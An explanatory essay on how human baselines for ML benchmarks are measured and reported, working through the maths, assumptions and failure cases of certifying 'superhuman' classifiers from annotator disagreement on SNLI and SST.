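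Human labels were not enough to settle the question this time. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or added its answer in about half the cases. Volkov and colleagues now have annotators check their labels against model predictions, and acknowledge that the predictions may sway the annotators. Correcting labels with models also makes it harder to use those labels as an independent test of models.

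Harder tests don't avoid the problem. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that models get wrong, and models tend to be marked wrong when an image's label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of its images are mislabeled, although the estimate for images from outside ImageNet relies on a single annotator. If so, a perfect classifier that gave one answer per image would score around 64%, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence about whether people are still ahead.

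### GLUE

GLUE is a set of nine tests of English, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether a sentence is grammatical. It was released without a full human baseline. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) provided one after the best model's average score had risen from 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year.

Nangia and Bowman hired online workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and turned away anyone who got fewer than 65% of those right. For each task they drew 500 test items at random (145 for the smallest task), collected five answers per item and took the majority vote. The average human score was 87.1. They call this a conservative estimate because the workers had so little training. On the grammar task, linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, compared with 66.4 for the workers and 65.4 for the best model,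 BigBird.

People's lead over BigBird in the average score comes entirely from one task, WNLI. People beat BigBird by 30.8 points on that task, where no model did better than always giving the most common answer. Averaged over the other eight tasks, BigBird scored 86.2 and people scored 85.9. This comparison isn't quite fair, because GLUE's organisers revised one of the eight tests between the two measurements, so people and BigBird answered different versions of it.

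BigBird was ahead of people on three tasks. Its largest lead was on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where it matched 89.6% of the reference labels and people matched 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman couldn't work out what rule the labels followed and struggled to write instructions that fitted them. The models could instead learn from 364,000 labelled examples. When the researchers trained another model, BERT, on only 1,000 examples, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.8%, below the human score. On items where all five workers gave the same answer, the reference label was different about 11% of the time. Some of those labels may be wrong, and others may follow a convention that nobody told the workers about. In either case, much of BigBird's lead on this task came from learning patterns in the reference labels, which doesn't show that it understood the questions better than people do.

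### SuperGLUE

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) followed in the same year with harder tasks and stricter rules about who could take part. Workers practised first and compared their answers with the reference labels, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the test. The human figure on these tasks is again a majority vote of five people, so to pass it a model has to beat a panel of above-average workers.

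But the panel answered very few items. Tedeschi and colleagues report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the organisers estimated human performance on 100 random test items per task, for the six tasks where they didn't take a figure from an earlier paper. Models answer the full test. If the panel gets 90 of 100 right, the 95% margin is about six points either way. A model could therefore appear several points above or below the human figure even if the two were equally accurate, and a leaderboard that prints both numbers to one decimal place doesn't show this uncertainty.

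Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the human baselines are not reliable, and question whether it is fair to call the models that beat them superhuman. A human score from 100 items can be too high as easily as too low, but the difference in training favours the models. For most tasks, a model learns from thousands of labelled examples, while a worker gets a page of instructions and a short practice session. Needing less training counts in people's favour when comparing how fast each learns a task, but a comparison of accuracy should give workers as much training as they can use, as the ImageNet labellers of 2020 had.

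### What should a human baseline report?

Researchers have begun to write down what a reader needs to know about a human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks for:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them
- the human scores, and any differences between the test that people took and the test that the model took
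- the conditions, including what resources people could use
- if there is no human baseline, the reason and some other point of comparison.

Evaluation practice still fell short of the standard when it came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports that AI developers had published that spring and found that they departed noticeably from the criteria. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that their creators rarely used statistical tests. Without such tests, a reader can't tell whether a model's lead over people is real or due to chance.

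Full reporting would have helped with SuperGLUE, where the small number of items was easy to overlook, but it would have helped less with ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues had already described the two annotators' training, the number of images and the web page they worked with, and He and colleagues repeated most of this next to their own result. Readers could have seen that the human score had a margin of error about eight times as wide as the program's, but they could not have learned from either paper how much the labels would matter. The 2022 review raised ViT-3B's score by 1.6 points, ten times the lead that He and colleagues had reported, without any change to the model.

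## How can human disagreement certify a superhuman model?

If two people give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct answer. So people who often disagree can't be very accurate on average. Xu and colleagues used this fact in a paper written in 2021 and published at ICLR in 2023 to certify that a model outperforms people without observing any oracle labels. They derive an upper bound on the average annotator's oracle accuracy from the disagreement between annotators, and a lower bound on the model's oracle accuracy from its agreement with the aggregated label. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

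The method needs a test set in which several people labelled every item and their separate labels are available, not just the vote. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes one such test set, SNLI. Each item pairs a photo caption with a second sentence. From the caption alone, a person has to decide whether the second sentence is definitely true (entailment, E), might be true (neutral, N) or is definitely false (contradiction, C). One worker wrote the second sentence to fit one of the three answers, and four others judged the result, so each item has five labels.

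The project's website, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, shows five items with all their labels. Each item has labels from five annotators, who form ten pairs.

| Caption | Second sentence | Labels | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man inspects a uniform | He is asleep | C C C C C | 10 |
| Two men smile | They are laughing at some cats | N N E N N | 6 |
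| Race car starts up before a crowd | Man drives on a lonely road | C C C C C | 10 |
| Men play soccer | They are playing a sport | E E E E E | 10 |
| Smiling woman in costume holds an umbrella | Her costume is a fairy costume | N N E C N | 3 |

Altogether 39 of the 50 pairs agree, or 78%.

### A cap on the average annotator

Let *h*ᵢ be annotator *i*'s label on a random item, *o* the oracle label, and *p*ᵢ = P(*h*ᵢ = *o*) the annotator's oracle accuracy. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator's being right doesn't make another less likely to be right:

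P(*h*ᵢ = *o* | *h*ⱼ = *o*) ≥ P(*h*ᵢ = *o*)

They consider this likely because people tend to get the same easy items right and the same hard items wrong, and because annotators may have similar backgrounds.

1. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong. So P(*h*ᵢ = *h*ⱼ) is at least the probability that both are right.
2. The probability that both are right is *p*ⱼ × P(*h*ᵢ = *o* | *h*ⱼ = *o*). By the assumption, this is at least *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ.
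3. So P(*h*ᵢ = *h*ⱼ) ≥ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ for any two annotators. It also holds when *i* and *j* are the same person, because everyone agrees with themselves 100% of the time.
4. With *K* annotators there are *K*² combinations of *i* and *j*. Averaged over all of them, *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ is exactly the square of the annotators' average accuracy.

Taking the square root gives the cap:

average accuracy ≤ *U* = √( (1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*h*ᵢ = *h*ⱼ) )

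The sum includes *K* combinations that compare an annotator with themselves. These contain no information about accuracy, but they raise the cap. With five annotators they make up a fifth of the total, so the average for the five SNLI items is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.824, and *U* is 90.8%. Xu and colleagues call this the theoretical upper bound. They also define an empirical upper bound, the square root of the mean agreement between different annotators, which is √0.78, or 88.3%, for the five items. The two bounds converge as the number of annotators grows. Xu and colleagues use the empirical one for their confidence scores because it is usually closer to the truth.

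The proof covers only the theoretical version. The empirical version can be too low if some annotators are more accurate than others. Suppose one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time. They agree on 60% of items, so the empirical cap is √0.6 = 77.5%, but their average accuracy is 80%. In general, under the same assumption,

(average accuracy)² ≤ (empirical *U*)² + *s*²/*K*

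where *s*² is the variance of the annotators' accuracies. This correction is probably tiny for SNLI. Different people labelled different items, so "annotator 3" is a column of labels from many workers, and the columns should be about equally accurate.

The cap depends on where people make mistakes. The three annotators got nine, seven and six photographs out of ten right, an average of 73.3%. If their mistakes coincide as far as possible, they agree 80% of the time and the empirical cap is 89.4%, which is correct but far too high. If no two of them are ever wrong on the same photograph, they agree only 46.7% of the time and the empirical cap is 68.3%, below their true average. The assumption rules out this second arrangement because, when one annotator is right, the others are more likely to be wrong.

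### How much does the cap depend on the assumption?

A slightly weaker cap needs no assumption except that each item has one correct answer. Suppose two annotators agree on 77 of 100 items. Both could be right on all 77, but at most one of them can be right on each of the other 23. Together they have at most 77 + 77 + 23 = 177 correct answers, an average of 88.5%. In general,

average accuracy ≤ (1 + mean agreement) / 2

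and this holds for any number of annotators, because it holds for every pair of them. It also holds when their accuracies differ. The table compares it with the caps that Xu and colleagues report for SNLI and for the two-class (SST-2) and five-class (SST-5) versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The agreement figures are the squares of the empirical caps.

| | Annotators per item | Mean agreement | Empirical *U* | Cap without the assumption | Theoretical *U* |
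|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5 | 77.3% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| SST-2 | 3 | 88.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| SST-5 | 3 | 43.6% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 79.0% |

On all three datasets, the cap without the assumption is lower than the theoretical *U*, and therefore more useful. For SNLI and SST-2, it is within a point of the empirical *U*. So the assumption that annotators' successes are positively correlated makes much difference only when agreement is low, as with SST-5.

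### A floor under the model

Let *m* be the model's answer and *r* the aggregated label, usually the majority vote. Xu and colleagues assume that on items where the vote is wrong, the model gives the oracle label at least as often as it gives any single wrong label *x*:

P(*m* = *o* | *r* ≠ *o*) ≥ P(*m* = *x* | *r* ≠ *o*)

The proof compares the model's agreement with the vote, *L*, with its oracle accuracy. Both break down by whether the vote is right:

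- *L* = P(*m* = *r*) = P(*m* = *o* | *r* = *o*) P(*r* = *o*) + P(*m* = *r* | *r* ≠ *o*) P(*r* ≠ *o*)
- oracle accuracy = P(*m* = *o*) = P(*m* = *o* | *r* = *o*) P(*r* = *o*) + P(*m* = *o* | *r* ≠ *o*) P(*r* ≠ *o*)

The first terms are equal because, when the vote is right, the model matches it exactly when the model is also right. The last terms cover the items where the vote is wrong. By assumption, the model gives the correct answer on these items at least as often as it repeats the vote's mistake, so *L* can't exceed the oracle accuracy. With more than two classes, *x* has to be whichever wrong answer the vote gave on each item, since that answer counts as a match.

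Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild and point out that even random guessing satisfies it, since a guesser picks the correct label as often as any other. The requirement is stronger for a model that has learned from people. With two classes, the assumption means that the model repeats no more than half of the vote's mistakes. This follows from the formula for repeated mistakes (measured accuracy = 1 − *w* − *e* + 2*c*). The model's error rate is *w*, so *L* equals the oracle accuracy minus *e* plus 2*c*, and the floor is valid only if *c* is at most half of *e*.

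Suppose the vote is wrong on 6% of items and the model has an oracle accuracy of 94%.

| Share of all items on which the model repeats the vote's mistake | Agreement with the vote, *L* | Is *L* a valid floor? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | yes |
| 3% | 94% | yes, exactly |
| 5% | 98% | no |
| 6% | 100% | no |

The floor, *L*, is the model's ordinary measured accuracy on a test set with aggregated labels. Researchers can therefore take *L* from a published result without running the model again. They need the annotators' individual labels only to calculate *U*.

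### Why several annotators are necessary

A single annotator's labels would also give a valid floor under the same assumption, but it would usually be too low to be useful. In the earlier two-class example, annotators who are each 80% accurate and err independently agree on 68% of items, so the empirical cap is √0.68 = 82.5%. A perfect model would agree with one annotator on 80% of items, which is below the cap, but with a vote of three on 89.6%, which is above it.

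To be certified, an imperfect model must outperform people by a margin that depends on the number of annotators. The last two columns give the oracle accuracy at which a model's floor reaches the cap, assuming its errors are independent of the vote's and the test set is unlimited.

| Annotators | Accuracy of their vote | Accuracy needed with the empirical cap | Accuracy needed with the theoretical cap |
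|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 83.2% | 85.0% |

An 88% accurate model is much more accurate than the average annotator, but it gets no certificate with three annotators and the empirical cap. So the lack of a certificate is only weak evidence that a model is not superhuman. Xu and colleagues advise using more annotators than the task has classes.

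### Adding sampling error

So far *U* and *L* have been rates on an unlimited supply of items. On a real test set of *N* items, both are estimates, and chance could make the model look better than it is in two ways. The annotators might agree less than usual, which makes the cap *U* too low, or the model might match the vote more often than usual, which makes the floor *L* too high.

Xu and colleagues allow for each with a safety margin. They add *t*ᵤ to the measured agreement between annotators and subtract *t*ₗ from the model's measured score. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that luck exceeds a margin of *t* in one particular direction is at most exp(−2*Nt*²). They then make the margins as large as the model's lead allows, so that the lowered floor just meets the raised cap:

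*L* − *t*ₗ = √(*U*² + *t*ᵤ)

The margin *t*ᵤ goes inside the square root because the quantity measured on the sample is the agreement rate, which is *U*², not *U*. The confidence score is what remains after subtracting the chance of each kind of bad luck:

*S* = 1 − exp(−2*Nt*ᵤ²) − exp(−2*Nt*ₗ²)

Adding the two chances is cautious but safe, because the chance that at least one of the events happens can't be greater than the sum, however the events are related.

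If the assumptions hold and the model is no better than the average annotator, a test would show a lead this large at most about 1 − *S* of the time. That doesn't make *S* the probability that the model is superhuman. *S* accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't fall if the model shares the annotators' mistakes.

There are many ways to divide the lead between the two margins, and each gives a different *S*. Xu and colleagues use two:

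- **Heuristic margin separation** sets *t*ᵤ to half the lead, (*L* − *U*)/2, and calculates *t*ₗ from the equation above.
- **Optimal margin separation** starts from the same point and adjusts *t*ᵤ in small steps to increase *S*.

Half the lead is a rather small value for *t*ᵤ. Raising the agreement rate by two points raises its square root by only about one point, so *t*ₗ is larger than *t*ᵤ. Most of the remaining risk is then that the annotators agreed less than usual on the sample, and shifting some of the margin to *t*ᵤ reduces the total risk.

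### SemBERT on SNLI

SemBERT is a version of the language model BERT that also receives labels marking who did what to whom in each sentence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding*, report that it matched 91.9% of the SNLI test labels, the best published result at the time. The empirical cap is 87.9%, so SemBERT leads by four points. With half of the lead as *t*ᵤ, the calculation is:

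1. *t*ᵤ = (0.919 − 0.879)/2 = 0.02
2. Raised cap = √(0.879² + 0.02) = √0.7926 = 0.8903
3. *t*ₗ = 0.919 − 0.8903 = 0.0287
4. exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = exp(−8) = 0.00034
5. exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.0287²) = exp(−16.5) = 0.00000007
6. *S* = 1 − 0.00034 − 0.00000007 = 0.9997

Xu and colleagues report 0.9999 with optimal margin separation, but their procedure stops after 100 small steps, before reaching the true optimum. Setting *t*ᵤ to about 0.026 gives 0.999996, though the difference has no practical importance.

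A plain BERT without SemBERT's extra labels also gets the certificate. Zhang and colleagues trained one of the same type that scored 91.6%, and the same calculation gives it a confidence of 0.999. The result also holds without the assumption about annotators. If the cap is (1 + mean agreement)/2, or 88.6%, the best division of the lead still gives *S* above 0.999. The certificate then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the model doesn't repeat too many of the vote's mistakes.

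The inputs are not known precisely enough to justify four decimal places. On about 2% of SNLI items, no three of the five annotators chose the same answer, and Bowman and colleagues leave these items out when they score models. *StructBERT* (2019), another paper on a variant of BERT, gives the size of the remaining test set as 9,824 items, while the calculation uses 10,000. Using 9,824 for *N* makes no noticeable difference to *S*. But if *U* includes the omitted items, on which people disagree most, it is slightly too low for the items SemBERT was tested on. Without them the cap would be about 88.5%, and *S* about 0.997.

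There is a larger discrepancy in the agreement rate. Xu and colleagues' cap implies that two annotators agreed 77.3% of the time. Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.70 for the items with all five labels, in a validated set of about 57,000 that includes the test set. The three answers are about equally common, so two annotators would agree a third of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.70 means that they agreed about 80% of the time. The test items may be harder than the rest, or the two groups of researchers may have treated items with missing labels differently. With 80% agreement, the cap rises to 89.4% and *S* falls to 0.95 with the half-lead rule, or 0.99 with the best division. SemBERT still passes, but the chance of being misled by the sample rises from less than one in a thousand to between one and five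 in a hundred.

### BERT-large on SST-2

*BERT* (2018) reports that BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, matched 94.9% of the SST-2 test labels. That is one percentage point above the empirical cap of 93.9%. BERT-large would qualify as superhuman if the sample rates were exact, but its lead is a quarter of SemBERT's and the test set has only 1,821 sentences.

| | SemBERT on SNLI | BERT-large on SST-2 |
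|---|---|---|
| *N* | 10,000 | 1,821 |
| *L* | 0.919 | 0.949 |
| Empirical *U* | 0.879 | 0.939 |
| *t*ᵤ | 0.0200 | 0.0050 |
| *t*ₗ | 0.0287 | 0.0073 |
| exp(−2*Nt*ᵤ²) | 0.00034 | 0.91 |
| exp(−2*Nt*ₗ²) | 0.00000007 | 0.82 |
| *S* | 0.9997 | −0.73 |

*S* is a lower limit on a probability. Since probabilities can't be negative, a limit below zero adds no information, and it doesn't mean that BERT-large is less accurate than people. Dividing the lead differently doesn't help, since even the best division gives −0.27. Xu and colleagues list the confidence as less than zero.

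With the same one-point lead, BERT-large would need about 43,000 test sentences to reach 95% confidence, about 24 times as many as SST-2 has. To reach the same confidence on the existing 1,821 sentences, a model would have to match about 98.7% of the labels. StructBERT, the strongest SST-2 model that Xu and colleagues consider, matches 97.1%. Its lead of 3.2 points gives a confidence of only 47%, or 62% with the optimal division. OpenAI's first GPT model leads by only two points on SNLI, but its confidence is 85%, or 93% with the optimal division, because SNLI's test set is more than five times as large.

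## When does the certificate from human disagreement fail?

The certificate can fail if annotators' successes are negatively correlated or if the model repeats too many of the vote's mistakes. Researchers can't rule out either problem using a test set without oracle labels, so Xu and colleagues first tried their method on two tasks with known answers.

### Counting colours and shapes

A program drew images of 20 to 40 coloured objects and recorded how many of each kind it had drawn. Annotators had to name the most common of three colours in one task and the most common of five shapes in the other. Ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of the 100 images in each task. The researchers also trained two neural networks, a strong one on 512 images and a weak one on 128, to find the objects in an image so that a program could count them.

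| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator's oracle accuracy | 83.6% | 54.2% |
| An annotator's accuracy when another annotator is right | 85.0% | 58.6% |
| Mean Cohen's kappa between annotators | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Weak model's accuracy where the vote is wrong | 100% | 57.9% |
| Strong model's accuracy where the vote is wrong | 100% | 89.5% |

Both assumptions held. Annotators were slightly more accurate when a colleague was right. When the vote was wrong, both models gave the oracle label more often than all the wrong labels combined, a stricter condition than the proof requires.

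The caps also held. If the possible answers were about equally common, the kappas imply that two annotators agreed on about 74% of the colour images and 39% of the shape images. The empirical caps are then about 86% for colours and 63% for shapes, two and eight points above the annotators' true averages. The strong model's floor rose above both versions of the cap when there were more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes. The weak model was only slightly better than people at colours, and its floor stayed very close to the empirical cap.

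The check of the second assumption rests on few images. The two shape percentages are consistent with 11 and 17 correct answers out of 19, so the vote was probably wrong on about 19 images. With so few, the weak model's accuracy over many such images could be from about 34% to 80%.

A more serious limitation is that the models almost certainly learned from correct labels rather than human ones. Xu and colleagues describe hiring people only for the 100 test images in each task, and the training images came from the same kind of random generator, which already had the correct answers. A network trained on correct answers can't pick up people's mistakes from its labels, and a person who misjudges a crowded picture at a glance probably errs for different reasons than a network that miscounts. The experiments therefore support the method for models trained on correct answers, but most classifiers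 that need such a certificate were trained on human labels.

### Film reviews and photo captions

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published scores from 2015 to 2020 on the two sentiment tasks and SNLI. The best older networks scored well below the empirical cap on all three. Models such as BERT, which are first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, did much better.

| | SST-5 | SST-2 | SNLI |
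|---|---|---|---|
| Best older network | 51.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| First pre-trained model listed | 55.5% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| Best model listed | 59.1% | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| Empirical cap | 66.0% | 93.9% | 87.9% |

No model came close to the empirical cap on SST-5, but this doesn't mean that people were better at the task, since three annotators per sentence are too few for five classes. On the other two tasks, four models scored above the cap, but only SemBERT on SNLI had a confidence above 95%.

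### A cap that the proof doesn't cover

All the published confidence scores use the empirical cap, but the theorem proves only the theoretical one. A certificate can therefore be false even when both assumptions hold.

If one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, their average accuracy is 75%, but the empirical cap is only 70.7%. Suppose the dataset's creators know which annotator is better and use that person's labels as the reference. A model with an oracle accuracy of 73% then has a floor of 73%, which is above the cap, so it gets a certificate despite being less accurate than the average annotator. With the theoretical cap, which is √0.75, or 86.6%, the model correctly gets no certificate.

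This can't happen if each item goes to people drawn at random from a large pool. Let *q* be the share of the pool that would label a given item correctly. Two such people working separately are both right with probability *q*², so their agreement rate over all items is at least the average of *q*². That average is never less than the square of the average *q*, which is the annotators' average accuracy. For example, if half of the items have *q* = 100% and half have *q* = 50%, the average of *q*² is 0.625 and the square of the average is 0.5625. The square root of the agreement rate is therefore a valid cap on average accuracy. Random assignment guarantees that annotators' successes are positively correlated, so we don't need to assume it.

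Xu and colleagues describe the annotators of the existing datasets they used as a sample from a "large and diverse pool". That is only partly true of SNLI. Bowman and colleagues report that about 2,500 workers wrote the sentences, but that they restricted the checking to about 30 trusted workers after finding some random guessing in an early batch. Each item has five labels, one from its writer and four from this smaller group.

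Neither departure matters much compared with SemBERT's four-point lead. With a pool of 30, drawing two different people, instead of allowing the same person to be drawn twice, could make the cap too low by about 0.2 points. If the writers were ten points more accurate than the checkers, the cap would be too low by another 0.02 points.

Anyone who wants a proven cap can choose between two. One is the theoretical cap from Xu and colleagues, who don't report confidence scores for it, though their formula gives them. For SemBERT, switching to this cap raises the cap from 87.9% to 90.4%, cuts the lead to 1.5 points, and lowers the confidence from 0.9997 to 0.58. The other proven cap is (1 + mean agreement)/2, which assumes only that each item has one correct answer. The table shows the confidence when the lead is divided to give the highest confidence.

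| Model | Empirical cap | (1 + mean agreement)/2 | Theoretical cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemBERT, SNLI | over 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
| First GPT, SNLI | 0.93 | 0.56 | none, score is below the cap |
| StructBERT, SST-2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | below zero |

The complaint about the empirical cap does not invalidate SemBERT's certificate. The low figure of 0.71 comes from a weakness in the cap's formula, which includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves.

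### A model that copies the vote

The assumption about the model is harder to defend. Suppose that in a two-class task, 60% of the items are easy, and annotators are right on these 90% of the time. On the other 40% of items, they share a misconception and are right only 40% of the time. Apart from this misconception, their errors are independent.

- Average annotator: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.
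- Majority vote of a large panel: right on all the easy items and wrong on all the hard ones, so 60%.
- Agreement between two annotators: 82% on easy items and 52% on hard ones, or 70% overall.
- Empirical cap: √0.70 = 83.7%.

A model that copies the vote matches it on 100% of items, so its floor is 16 points above the cap. On 10,000 items the confidence score is practically 1. But the model's oracle accuracy is 60%, ten points below the average annotator's. The cap is valid here, and annotators' successes are positively correlated, as required. The certificate fails because it assumes that when the vote is wrong, the model gives the oracle label at least as often as the wrong one. This model never gives the oracle label in those cases.

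Most models would copy some of the mistakes and correct others. In the next table, every model is right on all the easy items, and they differ only in how many hard items they get right.

| Hard items the model gets right | Oracle accuracy | Agreement with the vote | Gets a certificate? | More accurate than the average annotator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | yes | no |
| 20% | 68% | 92% | yes | no |
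| 30% | 72% | 88% | yes | yes |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | no | yes |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | no | yes |

On this task the method certifies the worst models and rejects the best. The perfect model ranks last because its answers differ from the vote on every hard item.

Neither more annotators nor a better formula applied to the same data would help. Suppose the oracle labels of the hard items were reversed, so that annotators were right on 60% of them instead of 40%. Every human label and model answer would stay the same, but the vote would always be right and the copy would be a perfect classifier. The certificate works in this case but fails in the original one, and telling the two apart requires knowledge from outside the data about whether people tend to be right on the hard items.

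### Do real models repeat enough mistakes?

A certificate can survive some copying. By the same breakdown that proves the floor,

oracle accuracy = *L* − (share of items where the model repeats the vote's mistake − share where it corrects one)

If the bracket is negative or zero, *L* is a valid floor. If it is positive, *L* is too high, but the model is still more accurate than the average annotator as long as the excess is smaller than its lead over the cap. Leaving sampling error aside, for the certificate to fail, SemBERT would have to repeat the vote's mistakes on at least four more items in every hundred than it corrects. That is impossible if the vote is wrong on only 3% of SNLI items. If the vote is wrong on 6%, SemBERT would have to repeat at least two thirds of its mistakes, and if it is wrong on 10%, at least two fifths. These minimums assume that SemBERT gives the third answer,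 which is also wrong, on the rest of the vote's mistakes. If it corrects the rest instead, the minimums rise to five sixths and seven tenths, respectively.

We can't calculate the vote's error rate from the labels. Bowman and colleagues report that all five labels matched on 58% of the items they checked, so at least one person disagreed on the other 42%. It would not be surprising if the vote were wrong on 6% of items.

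The skin cancer study by Hekler and colleagues directly tests the assumption, because it has both biopsies and dermatologists' votes. The vote was wrong on 35% of the test images. The study trained two networks of the same design, one on dermatologists' majority diagnoses and the other on biopsy results. The published scores imply that the first network repeated about 65% of the vote's mistakes, so the assumption fails for it and its supposed floor is 11 points too high. The second repeated about 37% of them, and its floor is valid, though about nine points below its oracle accuracy. The images were unusually difficult, and whether the first network would get a false certificate also depends on how often the dermatologists agreed with one another.

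### Habits in SNLI

SNLI gives a model many chances to learn from people's habits. For each caption, a worker had to write three sentences, one to fit each possible answer. A quick way to write a false sentence is to reuse one that contradicts most captions. In the published examples, a caption about a man inspecting a uniform is paired with "The man is sleeping", which would be false of almost anyone photographed doing something. An easy way to write a sentence that might be true is to add a detail. In the project's example for workers, two dogs running through a field become puppies running to catch a stick.

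Bowman and colleagues saw a few workers reuse the same sentence for many captions and warned against it. They checked only about a tenth of the data, so most training labels are the class the writer was asked to write a sentence for. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of these can learn that "sleeping" suggests a contradiction and that an added detail suggests neutral.

An early classifier in the same paper could have done this. Its features included every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the second sentence, regardless of the caption, along with simple comparisons between the two sentences. It matched 78.2% of the test labels, when guessing would match about a third. We can't tell from this score how much the classifier relied on habits and how much on legitimate clues, since the word "sleeping" does contradict many captions. The Quora questions in GLUE provide firmer evidence,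 because BigBird beat people on them largely by learning patterns in the reference labels.

Using such a habit doesn't by itself invalidate the certificate, which concerns only how often the model is right. It becomes a problem when the habit leads the model to the same wrong answer as the vote. Suppose the caption is "A man lies in a hammock" and the writer offers "The man is sleeping" as the false sentence. The correct answer is neutral. The writer's label counts as one of the five votes, so if two of the four checkers also choose contradiction, the vote is wrong, and a model that has learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction will match it.

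The habits of SNLI's writers also limit what the certificate covers. A model that relies on these habits may be more accurate than people on SNLI's test items but less accurate on sentences written for another purpose. The same writers produced both the training and test sentences, so we can't tell from the test whether a model relies on their habits.

### Better than whom?

Even a valid certificate compares a model only with the average annotator. SNLI's annotators were online workers, so SemBERT's certificate compares it with one of them chosen at random. Xu and colleagues hope their method will help decide when a model's diagnosis should count for more than a doctor's, or whether courts should leave sentencing to an algorithm. To answer those questions, several doctors or judges would have to label every case.

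A pool that includes careless people makes the certificate easier to get. Suppose five annotators on a two-class task are each 90% accurate and err independently. The empirical cap is 90.6%, and a model that is 88% accurate has a floor of about 87%, so it gets no certificate. If one annotator is replaced by someone who guesses, the cap falls to about 83% but the floor only to about 86%, so the same model gets the certificate even though it is less accurate than the other four annotators.

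| | Five careful annotators | Four careful, one guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Empirical cap | 90.6% | 83.2% |
| Floor of a model that is 88% accurate | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Certificate on an unlimited test set | no | yes |

The cap falls by seven points, while the vote loses little accuracy because the other four people usually outvote the guesser. The certificate is correct, since 88% is more than 82%, but the model is less accurate than four of the five people. Bowman and colleagues made the comparison more demanding by removing the random guessers from SNLI.

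Disagreement can't show that a model beats the best annotator in the pool either. Labels alone can never rule out the possibility that one annotator is right every time and the others are wrong wherever they differ from that person. Disagreement also can't show that a model beats the vote, because the floor measures agreement with the vote, so the vote itself scores 100%.

Tedeschi and colleagues raise a similar concern about "superhuman" claims on language tests, where the human score often doesn't represent what capable people can do. The certificate at least has a precise meaning, which is that the classifier is more accurate than one randomly chosen worker. The problem arises when headline writers call this "superhuman".

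An average also leaves out how bad the individual mistakes are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, by rotating or mirroring boards in ways that can't affect the result. Leela's estimate of the current player's chance of winning usually changed little, but in some cases it changed by up to 69%, so at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

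### When people disagree without being wrong

The cap relies on counting every disagreement as at least one mistake. That follows if each item has one correct answer, but on some items both people's answers may be defensible.

Bowman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on this kind of task. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. SNLI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It ties both sentences to one photograph, so a dog in the second sentence is presumably the dog in the caption. Bowman and colleagues attribute some of the remaining disagreement to "the uncertainty inherent in naturalistic NLI".

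Suppose that 20% of items allow two answers, that 70% of readers choose the first and 30% the second, and that nobody gives an unacceptable answer. Two readers agree on 58% of these items and on all the others, or 91.6% overall, which gives an empirical cap of 95.7%. A model that always picks the more popular answer matches a vote of eleven people on about 98.4% of items. This is above the cap, so with enough items the model gets a certificate of superhuman accuracy even though the people made no mistakes.

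Whether that certificate is wrong depends on the definition of the oracle label. If the oracle label is whatever most readers would say, the readers who chose the second answer were wrong, and the model does predict the majority answer better than a single reader does. If both answers are acceptable, the model has no lead, because the model and the readers all score 100%.

On SST-5, the empirical cap of 66% implies that the average annotator misjudges at least a third of the sentences. People probably don't misunderstand film reviews that often. A simpler explanation is that they draw the line between "positive" and "very positive" in different places, which the dataset's fixed cut-offs turn into disagreement.

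Xu and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a single answer. For items with several correct labels, they suggest asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This works for a photograph that shows both a desk and a monitor. But in the boat example, people would still have to agree on whether "contradiction" is an acceptable answer, so some of the ambiguity would remain.

### Checking the assumptions

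Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail on some tasks, and give collusion between annotators as an example. Annotators who copied one another would raise the cap and make a certificate harder to get. To lower the cap, they would have to coordinate their mistakes so that no two of them were ever wrong on the same item.

They advise collecting a small number of oracle labels where possible and checking the assumptions on those. A few are enough to expose a gross failure. In the example of the model that copies the vote, 20 oracle labels would reveal about eight mistakes that the model and the vote share, and no mistakes in the vote that the model corrects.

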